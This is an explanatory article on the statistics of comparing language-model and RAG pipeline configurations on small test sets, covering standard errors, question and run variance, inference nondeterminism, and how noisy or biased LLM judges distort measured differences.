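# Comparing language-model pipeline configurations on small test sets: variance, test-set size and repeated runs

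## What a test score estimates and why small test sets mislead

A language-model pipeline is a system that answers a request in several steps, at least one of which calls a large language model, a program that generates text. Support assistants and document search tools that write out an answer are typical examples. The builders make choices at every step, such as which model to call, how to word its instructions (the prompt) and how many documents to fetch. One complete set of these choices is a configuration. To pick among configurations, a team usually collects some test questions, scores each configuration on them and keeps the one with the highest average. That average estimates a quantity the team cannot observe directly, and the estimate can be poor when the test has only a few dozen questions.

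Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard design for answering questions from a body of documents. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date and will not include a company's internal papers, so a RAG pipeline looks up documents first. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Sharma, 2025) describes a workflow in which a retriever uses the question to fetch a ranked list of documents, and the top few go to a generator, the language model that writes the answer from the question and documents. Some pipelines also reorder the documents before generation or fact-check the finished answer.

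Suppose a company builds such a pipeline over its staff handbook. Configuration A splits the handbook into passages of 1,000 characters. Configuration B uses passages of 500 characters and is otherwise identical. The team writes a test set of 50 questions with known answers, such as "How many days of parental leave does a new employee get?" They do one run of each configuration, where a run is a single pass over the whole test set. They score the answers with a metric, which is a rule that turns an answer into a number. Here, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. A gets 40 of the 50 questions right and B gets 43, so the scores are 80% and 86%, and B looks like the better choice.

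Six points sounds like a lot. It is three questions.

Decisions on this scale are common. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a typical case in which a developer must choose among 8 models and 5 prompts with 30 test items. In *RAG-NIMBF*, Hart and Weeger (2026) define a grid of 192 RAG configurations and score the ones they try on 100 questions each. Public tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, are often no bigger. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) lists nine from one leaderboard, five of which have between 33 and 65 tasks. Test sets are small largely because good test items are expensive. One set of 510 expert-annotated contracts cost about $2 million, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025).

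Small test sets would mislead less if researchers routinely reported how uncertain their scores were. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks (public test sets), found that researchers rarely performed statistical tests. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review found that 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many of the differences reported in the other 84% may be real, but readers can't tell which.

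### The standard error of an accuracy

The handbook team cares about the questions that staff will ask next year, and the 50 test questions represent those. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) formalizes this by treating test questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions. Anthropic's plain-language version, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls this population the "question universe". A configuration's true accuracy, p, is the share of that population it would get right. The observed accuracy estimates p, and the standard error is the typical distance between the two.

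For scores of 0 and 1 the standard error takes only a few steps to derive. Pick one question at random. Its score is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the mean is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent draws add up, so the number of right answers among n questions has variance np(1 − p). Turning that count into an accuracy means dividing it by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

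SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The true value of p is unknown, so the observed accuracy is used in its place. If the metric gives partial credit, the more general formula for the standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. Both formulas assume that the questions are independent draws. Ten questions about the same page of the handbook carry less information than ten about different pages, and the formulas then underestimate the standard error.

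With enough questions, the observed accuracy follows a bell-shaped normal distribution around p, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. That gives the usual 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed score to 1.96 above it. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. For an observed accuracy of 80%:

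| Questions (n) | Standard error | 95% half-width | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 11.1 points | 69% to 91% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 7.8 points | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 3.9 points | 76% to 84% |

Because n is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions. Configuration A's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%, and B's 86% is well inside that range.

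Overlapping intervals don't settle which configuration is better. Both answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question is more precise. But a small test set can separate two equally good configurations by chance. Suppose A and B both have a true accuracy of 80%. If their mistakes were unrelated, their scores would differ by three or more questions in about half of all 50-question tests. Real systems tend to miss the same questions, which narrows the gap. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models. At a correlation of 0.5, A and B would still differ by three or more questions in nearly 40% of such tests.

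The simple interval is also a little too narrow when n is small. In thousands of simulated tests with known true accuracies, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. The formula fails for scores near 0% or 100%. For example, a configuration that gets 20 of 20 right has an estimated standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about its accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval includes every value of p for which the observed count would be unsurprising, computing the standard error from that p instead of from the observed score. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%. For 40 out of 50 it runs from 67% to 89%, which is close to the simple interval, so the table above is a fair guide at moderate scores.

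### Where the noise comes from

A pipeline that always gives the same answer to a question still has a noisy test score, because the score depends on which questions are in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two deterministic systems take a test of 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and repeating the test gives the same scores. But if a system's true accuracy is one half, the number it gets right varies from one set of 100 questions to the next with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The gap of two is well within that, so another 100 questions of the same kind could easily put the first system ahead.

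The choice of questions introduces chance into a test score before any model produces output. The resulting variance is called question variance, and Hart and Weeger's experiment measured it by accident. One of their metrics, nDCG@5, rates from 0 to 1 how high the right passages rank among the first five that the retriever returns. The generator doesn't affect this metric, so configurations with the same retrieval settings and different generators should get identical values. Their values differed by up to 0.07, which Hart and Weeger attribute to different runs having used different subsets of questions. In the same study, 500-character passages scored 0.76 and 1,000-character passages scored 0.74. That difference of 0.02 is much smaller than the 0.07 that a change of questions can produce, so it is not a sound basis for choosing a passage length.

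The pipeline's answers also vary between runs, which is called run variance. A language model normally picks each next word at random from a weighted list, so the same configuration can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Variation can also begin at the search step, where a slightly different query brings back different documents and gives the generator different evidence. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) studies pipelines in which a model plans its own searches, and separates the variation between whole search trajectories from the variation between repeated answers to the same retrieved documents. Measuring either kind requires repetition. According to *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), a study of a RAG system in company use, most evaluations of such systems run each question only once, even though the variance between runs can be large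 enough to account for an apparent improvement.

The last source is the scoring. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes marking a free-text answer against a reference answer as "far from trivial", even with plenty of good references. For example, "twelve weeks, or sixteen for twins" may or may not count as a match for "12 weeks". Many teams use a judge, a language model that reads each answer and scores it. A judge has the same randomness as the pipeline, so it can pass an answer on one run and fail it on the next.

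### Noise and bias

Errors from these three sources can go in either direction, and they shrink with averaging if the team averages over the right thing: more questions for question variance, more runs for run variance, and more gradings for inconsistent grading by a judge. Averaging does not reduce bias, which is error that stays in the same direction.

Hart and Weeger provide another clear example of this. They compared a prompt asking for one short sentence with one asking for a full explanation. On METEOR, a metric that counts the overlap in wording between the answer and a reference, the detailed prompt scored 10 to 22 points lower with all five generators. The reference answers in their test set are only a few words long, so a full sentence loses points for its length even when it is right. On faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, as rated by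 a judge, the detailed prompt scored higher, by 7 to 13 points with four of the generators and by one point with the fifth. Testing on a hundred times as many questions would reproduce both results with much smaller error bars, but the team still wouldn't know which prompt to use.

Judges also have systematic biases. Arawjo lists preferences for longer or more confident answers, for answers in a particular position and for the judge's own output. If a judge passes 4% too many answers from both A and B, both scores are wrong and the difference between them is still right. But a bias distorts the difference when it favors one configuration, for example when B writes longer answers and the judge scores longer answers higher.

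Whether an error acts as noise or bias depends partly on what a team varies. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models score 141 items from a safety benchmark and found that the choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score. A team can reduce that part by averaging over several judges. If it uses only one, the judge's effect is a fixed offset that the team can't detect from its data, and adding questions only narrows the interval around the wrong value. In Messing's simulations, intervals that left out such sources of variance contained the true score less and less often as the sample size grew. Judges can also agree and still be wrong, so checking whether they are correct requires answers whose right score is already known.

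### Exactly these questions, or questions like them

All the arithmetic so far assumed that the team wants to know about performance on questions it has not yet seen, but it could choose to measure performance only on the questions in its test set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), published by the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

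Which sources of noise matter depends on which of the two accuracies a team wants to estimate. If the target is benchmark accuracy, the 50 handbook questions are the whole population of interest, so question variance drops out and only run variance and scoring noise remain. With a deterministic pipeline and an exact metric, those vanish too, and B is better than A on this benchmark, by 43 to 40. Likewise, in Wang's example the system with 52 right answers is the better one on those 100 questions. If the target is generalized accuracy, all three sources of noise matter, and the same scores are weak evidence that one system is better.

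Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading models on three benchmarks. On one of them, a set of hard science questions, the intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

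The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous for a pipeline team. Someone runs the same 50 questions five times, gets 42 to 44 right each time, and reports 86% plus or minus 2 percentage points as the accuracy users can expect. That spread leaves out the variance that comes from the choice of questions, because every run used the same ones. Wang finds this error in published work, including the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents on command-line tasks.

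Sometimes the fixed set is the right target. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions are public and a list of important open problems, where the goal is to solve those particular problems. A pipeline that fills in the same 40-field compliance form every month might also qualify. For a pipeline that handles new user requests, the team almost always means generalized accuracy.

Generalized accuracy applies only to questions *similar to those in the test set*. If the developers wrote the 50 questions with the handbook open, the score estimates accuracy on questions written that way. Employees who have never read the handbook will use other words and ask about things it doesn't cover. The resulting error is a bias, so a larger test set from the same developers wouldn't remove it.

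The same care applies to what the team says it has compared. Hardy and colleagues measured how reliably agent leaderboards rank complete systems and the models inside them, on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all signal). Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with the software around it, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models, judged apart from any particular software, scored between 0.15 and 0.84. How well a model suits the software around it is signal when choosing a system to deploy, but noise when ranking models. A team that finds its pipeline works better with one model than with another has learned something about its pipeline, but rather little about how the two models compare in general.

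### The order of the work

Once the target is clear, the team first measures its noise by running one unchanged configuration several times and by scoring the same answers more than once. It uses those measurements to choose the number of questions (n) and the number of runs of each configuration (K). More runs reduce run variance but not question variance. The team then runs every configuration on the same questions and tests the differences question by question. If it is selecting a winner from many candidates, it also needs to allow for the top score being partly due to luck. Finally, it reports the interval along with the average.

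A team has to plan its comparison before seeing the scores, because once it knows that B leads by three questions, it has an incentive to decide that 50 questions were enough. *MARO* (2026), a comparison of RAG systems on Korean policy reports, recommends a protocol along these lines: at least three runs of each configuration, averaging within each question before averaging across questions, paired comparisons, and a statement of which effect sizes each interval rules out.

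## Measuring how much identical runs differ

Before comparing configurations, a team should run configuration A several times on all 50 handbook questions, changing nothing, and record the score of every question in every run. Any difference between those runs is noise. If two runs of A often differ by three questions, B's three-question lead is weak evidence that passage length affects the score. A claimed improvement should be larger than the differences seen between runs of A. Even then, it could come from the choice of questions, which rerunning the same ones can't reveal.

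Identical runs can differ substantially. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the software company EPAM built to choose models for particular applications. Two runs of an identical plan over 20 database-conversion cases differed by 0.056 in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Measured differences between configurations were even less stable. In another benchmark, the same group repeated whole comparisons without changing anything, and the gap between the two configurations had a median spread of 14.4 percentage points across repeats, with a maximum of 32.7. In one comparison, an apparent gain of 23.3 points became a loss of 9.3 points when they ran it again.

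### Why the same configuration gives different answers

One reason identical runs differ is that the model chooses each next token, a word or part of a word, at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent that has a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking for clarification and 2% of denying the request. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the most likely option. The chance of looking up the order is 64% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different token can change everything after it. If one run looks up the order and another escalates the case, the two runs soon have different information to work from.

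At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable, but the output of hosted models still varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, gives the main reason. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 if the computer does the addition first, and as 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities at different times, which can change the token chosen when two are nearly tied.

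Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs. After the lab made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. The fix increased the running time of a test workload from 26 seconds to 42. Perhaps for this reason, deterministic serving is still largely confined to debugging and verification, according to *LLM-42* (2026). Newer work such as *CoRun* (2026) tries to reduce the slowdown. A team that calls a hosted model usually can't choose how the provider does its arithmetic, and some models, including GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature.

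These rounding differences can change a test score substantially. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. On some tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the 100 college mathematics questions. Variation was greater where answers were longer. When they ran the smallest model on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, the variation disappeared, which fits the batching explanation. The final version of the study, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, appeared in December 2025, but its models date from 2023 and 2024. Its percentages may therefore not apply to current models,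 although the cause probably does, since providers still batch requests.

Retrieval can also make identical runs differ, though a simple retriever need not. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, tested vector search, which converts texts into lists of numbers and fetches the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's. On an unchanged index, the standard methods could return the same results every time. But when they added about 1,980 documents to an index of about 7,920, roughly 20% of the original top 50 results dropped out. So if someone updates the handbook between A's run and B's, the comparison also measures the effect of the update. On an unchanged index, retrieval varies between runs mainly when a model decides what to search for, because the search text it generates can vary.

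Finally, identical runs can differ because a search service times out, a database changes, or a retry takes a different path. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this. Grynets and colleagues found that their software had turned a single network outage into 109 failed database-migration tasks. They now mark such cases as inconclusive and rerun them. A team should decide how to treat such failures before it sees the scores. It should count timeouts that would happen just as often in the live pipeline and rerun questions affected by a fault in the test setup.

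### Where runs of a live pipeline diverge

The most detailed evidence on retrieval decisions comes from *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, published by three Adobe researchers in November 2026. They studied a pipeline that answers questions about product documentation and decides what to search for and how often. They ran each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings. Each question had a known documentation page that answers it, and a run succeeded if the pipeline retrieved that page.

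The pipeline found the page in at least one of the ten runs for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten runs for 50.9%. The outcome therefore changed from run to run for 18.5% of the questions, or about 137. The average over all 7,390 runs was 61.5%. A single run would have given a score close to that without showing which questions had varying outcomes. Users would have very different experiences with a pipeline that always finds the page for the same 61.5% of questions and one that has a 61.5% chance of finding each page, but both would get the same average score.

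The researchers then compared every pair among the ten answers to each question, 45 pairs per question and 33,255 in all. A judge model judged the two answers not equivalent in 8,092 pairs, about a quarter. For each of these pairs, the researchers looked for the first step at which the two runs acted differently.

| First difference between the two runs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: number, type or content of searches | 3,555 | 43.9% |
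| Generation: same retrieval, different answer | 1,454 | 18.0% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 1,374 | 17.0% |
| One run took extra steps | 990 | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 476 | 5.9% |
| Other | 243 | 3.0% |

The most common single difference was the number of searches the pipeline sent in its first round, which accounted for 20.1% of differing pairs. For instance, when asked about admin and usage reporting in one product, the pipeline sent four searches in one run and three in another. Differences in generation could also be serious. In answer to "what is a development sandbox?", the pipeline wrote in one run that production sandboxes cannot be reset and in another that they can, with caution. The researchers counted 185 such contradictions between runs that had followed the same steps.

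The 18.0% probably understates how much the generation step varies. The method assigns each pair to the first difference, whether or not that difference caused the answers to diverge, so it assigns a pair to generation only when nothing earlier differed. The shares also depend on the researchers' cutoffs for when two searches count as different. Even so, a team that makes only its answer-writing step deterministic would still have much of the variation.

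### Estimating run variance question by question

Run noise can be measured by the standard deviation of the run scores, but five runs give a poor estimate of it. Suppose the handbook team runs configuration A five times and gets 41, 39, 40, 41 and 39 questions right. The standard deviation is one question, or 2 percentage points, but these five scores may be close together by luck.

Wang recommends an estimate that uses the result of every question. If chance affects each question independently, the variances add up as they did for the standard error, and the variance of a run's score is

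(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n² = v̄/n,

where vᵢ is the variance of question i's score from run to run and v̄ is the average of these variances. So the team estimates the variance within each question, averages over the questions and divides by n. For a question that A gets right in a share p̂ of its K runs, the estimate is

v = K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂).

The factor K/(K − 1) corrects for the tendency of a few runs to understate the spread. With five runs, v is 0 for a question with the same outcome every time, 0.20 for a four-to-one split and 0.30 for a three-to-two split. The team's 50 questions might look like this:

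| Right answers in 5 runs | Questions | v for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 50 | | 2.9 |

The average variance is 2.9/50 = 0.058. Dividing by 50 again gives 0.00116, whose square root is 0.034. A's score therefore varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, or 1.7 questions. The earlier estimate from the five run scores was only 2 points.

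Wang compares the two methods in a simulation of 100 questions and 5 runs in which every answer is a coin flip, so the true standard deviation of a run's score is 5 points. Over 10,000 repetitions, both methods give the correct variance on average, but the estimates based on the five run scores have about 500 times the variance of those based on the questions. In 95% of such experiments, the five run scores would give a standard deviation between 1.7 and 8.3 points, while the question-level method would give one between 4.8 and 5.2. The question-level method's advantage is smaller when fewer questions are uncertain. With ten coin-flip questions and the rest fixed, the factor is about 50, which still justifies the few lines of code the method needs.

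The difference between two independent runs has twice the variance of one run, so its standard deviation is √2 × 3.4 = 4.8 points. Two runs of the *same* configuration would then differ by three or more questions about 30% of the time. To compare A with B, the team adds the average within-question variances of the two configurations, which gives the run variance of the paired difference, σ_r². The team should measure the variance of both configurations, because a change to the pipeline can also change how much its runs vary. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) reports more variance between runs when a RAG pipeline retrieved more broadly, though from only three runs per configuration and with deliberately corrupted search results.

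Grynets and colleagues use a simpler rule, reporting a difference as an effect only if it is larger than the range of A's scores plus the range of B's. By that rule they dropped an 18.7-point improvement because the repeats had spread over 20.3 points. The rule guards well against false claims but misses most real improvements. In their simulation with five runs per configuration, a true difference had to be about 5.8 times the run-to-run standard deviation to have an 80% chance of passing. On the handbook test that would be 20 points. Extra runs make the rule less sensitive, because the range of a sample grows with its size. Grynets and colleagues therefore label a difference "suggestive" if it fails the rule but passes a conventional statistical test.

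The question-level formula assumes that each question's result varies between runs independently of the others. An outage that hits twenty questions at once breaks that assumption, so it makes sense to compare the formula's estimate with the one calculated from the run scores. If the five runs had given 41, 39, 40, 41 and 22, the run scores would vary far more than the formula predicts, and the team should look for a shared cause before doing any more statistics.

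By the same arithmetic, the published rates in the Adobe study imply that the standard deviation between runs in the share of pages found was at most about 0.8 points. The limit is this low because there were 739 questions. With 50 questions of the same kind, it would be about 3.2 points. A company could see a steady score on its large test set and wrongly conclude that the score on its small one is just as steady.

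### Run noise on tests of 30 or 40 questions

Mathematics competitions have become popular tests of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, but each competition has few problems. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran each of nine open models with 20 different random seeds on test sets that included AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds.

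The 15-point standard deviation looks too high. The variance of a right-or-wrong score can't exceed 0.25, so independent answers to 30 questions give a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In the paper's main results, based on ten seeds, the largest standard deviation on AIME'24 is 8.9 points. The 15 may be the full range between the best and worst runs. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is large when published improvements are often about that size. On a set of 500 problems, most standard deviations are below 2 points.

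Repeated runs failed to confirm some published gains. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several of these tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement over the model Open-RS was built from. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. The number of runs a pipeline team should do depends on how run variance compares with question variance.

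Averaging several answers per question reduces noise, but scores on a short test can still be noisy. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), each score is an average over eight attempts at every problem. Three evaluations of the small model Qwen3-1.7B gave 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on one competition, HMMT25. Averaged over four competitions, the three scores were much closer, at 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%.

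Hardware can also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran identical evaluations on five computing clusters, and one model's AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points even after averaging over seeds. Some of that difference is probably run-to-run noise that averaging didn't remove, but it is still a good reason not to run A on one provider in March and B on another in April. Alternating runs of A and B on the same service spreads any gradual change in the service over both.

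Some pipelines are less noisy than this. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5's success rate was close to 96% in each of three runs on the same task. A system that is nearly always right has little room to vary. A team can only find out how noisy its own pipeline is by rerunning it.

### What fixed seeds and caches can do

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. With the same seed, model, input and numerical conditions, the software makes the same draws and produces the same text. A cache stores each answer and returns it when the same request is repeated. Fixed seeds and caches are both useful for debugging, and stored answers let a team test its scoring separately from its pipeline. Keeping the retrieved documents fixed shows how much variation remains in the generation step.

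A fixed seed or a cache can make a score repeatable without making it representative. If A's score varies between 37 and 43 from run to run, a fixed seed picks one of those scores and a cache repeats it, but users will get newly sampled answers. Leaving the cache on when measuring how much runs of the same configuration differ is worse, because every run after the first returns the stored answers. The measured noise is then zero, and any difference between A and B looks real. The team should switch off the cache and use a new seed for each run.

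Giving A and B the same seed doesn't cancel out the random variation between them. The two configurations send the model different text, so the model assigns different probabilities to the next token, and the same random numbers soon produce unrelated answers. Wang calls fixed seeds and low temperatures brittle because they only work on the exact same model.

Lowering the temperature for the test also changes the system being tested. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that their models were generally more accurate at higher temperatures, although the scores were less stable. If users will get answers generated at a temperature of 0.7, the test should use that temperature too.

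A low temperature may not reduce the total noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but run variance was the larger part at 0.8 and question variance was the larger part at 0.2. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time at a high temperature, it will get that question right nearly always or nearly never at a low one. Reruns will then agree with each other, but the score will depend more on which questions are in the test.

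## Measuring what the metric or judge adds

When a team reruns configuration A and scores the new answers, a question's score can change because the answer changed or because the grading did. Rerunning the pipeline can't separate these causes, but the team can measure the variation from grading alone by grading the same saved answers several times. This takes much less compute because the pipeline doesn't have to run again. The amount of variation to expect depends on how the metric turns an answer into a number.

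### How common metrics work

Exact match gives 1 point if the answer and the reference are the same string, and 0 otherwise. It always gives the same answer the same score, but a harmless change of wording can lose the full point. If the reference is "12 weeks" and a pipeline answers "12 weeks" in one run and "twelve weeks" in the next, the score drops from 1 to 0, which adds to the variance between runs. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, leaves exact match out of its overall score for extracted topics because exact match is too sensitive to minor differences in wording.

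Word-overlap metrics such as METEOR, ROUGE and BLEU are just as repeatable, and a reworded answer loses fewer points. But "16 weeks of paid leave" shares four of its five words with "12 weeks of paid leave", so a wrong answer can get most of the credit.

Measuring faithfulness takes a language model. In the usual method, from *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a model splits the answer into short statements, then decides whether the retrieved text supports each one. Both steps can vary. An answer with three supported statements out of four scores 75%, and one changed verdict makes that 50% or 100%. If the model instead splits the same answer into five statements, one of them unsupported, the score is 80%.

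Es and colleagues tested the recipe by using it to pick the more faithful of two answers to each of 50 questions. Its choices matched those of human annotators 95% of the time, compared with 72% when a model scored each answer from 0 to 10. However, one answer in each pair came from a model that had not seen the source text, and answers from two configurations of the same pipeline will usually be much harder to tell apart.

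Faithfulness scores can also be misleading when retrieval fails. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, applied RAGAS to 20 answers. All of them scored below 100%, including five that Mohammadi judged to have no unsupported claims, because RAGAS counted statements like "I don't have that information" as unsupported. DeepEval's faithfulness metric checks only that the answer doesn't contradict the retrieved text. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), pipelines with working retrievers scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on that metric, while a pipeline with no retrieved text scored higher, at 0.978.

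In the last common method, a judge uses a written rubric to pass or fail each answer or to give it points. The noise in these grades depends heavily on the task and the criterion. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), judges graded the same answers three times. On open-ended conversation questions, the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. On summaries, two of the judges were fairly consistent about coherence but not about fluency.

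### Grading the same answers again

To measure grading noise, the team saves the answers from one run of A and one run of B, along with the passages each retrieved. It grades every answer five times with the cache off. Then it repeats the grading with a second judge, preferably from another company, and with a reworded rubric that has the same meaning.

Suppose a judge graded each of A's 50 saved handbook answers five times. It gives the same verdict every time on 46 answers, splits four to one on three, and splits three to two on one. The formula for variance within a question gives 0.20 for each four-to-one split and 0.30 for the three-to-two split. The total is 3 × 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.9, or an average of 0.018 per question. The standard deviation of the score from grading alone is therefore √(0.018/50), or 1.9 points.

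The five full runs of A had an average variance of 0.058 per question, about a third of which came from grading and the rest from the pipeline. Grading each answer three times and averaging would cut the grading part to 0.006, but this would lower the standard deviation between runs only modestly, from 3.4 points to 3.0. If grading had accounted for most of the variance, extra gradings would have been more worthwhile than extra runs.

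Even small grading noise can matter when configurations have similar scores. *MÖVE* regraded 200 items ten times and got score intervals 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as the gaps between neighboring models in its ranking. Disagreement between judges was larger. Scale AI, which sells evaluation services, reports that results of identical evaluations changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next, so it is safer to grade A and B in the same session, in mixed order.

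The result to check with a second judge is the difference between A and B. A stricter judge that lowers both scores equally doesn't change the comparison. But if the first judge gives A 80% and B 86%, and the second gives A 74% and B 73%, B's lead depended on the choice of judge.

Mohammadi found a case like this in November 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each wrote 150 answers to three-part questions, using reference material that often covered only some of the parts. With Haiku as the judge, Haiku handled 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 44%, a difference of 10 points (95% interval 1 to 19). When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same answers, Haiku scored 30% and Llama 32% (95% interval for the difference −11 to 8). Haiku may have favored its own answers, but the two models also write differently, which could explain the change instead. Mohammadi's data can't distinguish between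 these explanations.

Changing what a rubric asks for is different from rewording it. Mohammadi added a verdict for correct answers that also make an unsupported claim, and the judge's agreement with hand labels fell from 28 of 30 parts to 18 of 30 on a new sample. Five of the twelve disagreements were Mohammadi's labeling errors. Agreement measured under one rubric therefore doesn't carry over to a rubric with different criteria, and the human labels need checking too.

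If B leads by 6 points and the lead stays between 4 and 8 across these regradings, grading noise is probably not the main problem. If the lead ranges from −2 to 9, the team should work on its judge before writing more questions. A stable lead could still be wrong, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's consistency separately from its agreement with human ratings.

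### How judge errors distort a difference

A judge that gives pass or fail can make two kinds of mistake. Let s be the share of right answers that it accepts (its sensitivity) and c the share of wrong answers that it rejects (its specificity). If a configuration's true accuracy is p, the judge passes

ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

of its answers: the right answers it accepts plus the wrong ones it fails to reject.

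Suppose the judge accepts a share s = 90% of right answers and rejects a share c = 80% of wrong ones. Configuration A is right 70% of the time, so its measured score is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69%. B is right 80% of the time and scores 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 76%, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. A judge with the same error rates on both configurations multiplies the gap by s + c − 1, which is 0.7 here. The better configuration still scores higher on average, but the smaller gap is harder to detect. The number of questions needed grows with one over the square of the gap, so this judge roughly doubles it.

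Now suppose that B, too, is right only 70% of the time, but writes longer and more confident answers, so the judge rejects only 60% of its wrong ones. A still scores 69%, while B scores 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 75%. B appears to lead by 6 points even though the two configurations are equally accurate.

More data makes a false lead look more convincing. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be about 9 points with 50 questions, and a careful team would not trust a 6-point lead. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 2 points, and the same false lead would look like a clear result. More runs would have the same effect.

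Small differences in a judge's accuracy between two versions of a product can reverse the result of a comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), by a Spotify researcher, gives an example in which the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The new version's true success rate is 65%, 2 points higher than the old version's. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version's answers, the measured change is 0.85 × 2 − 0.65 × 3 = −0.25 points, so the new version appears slightly worse.

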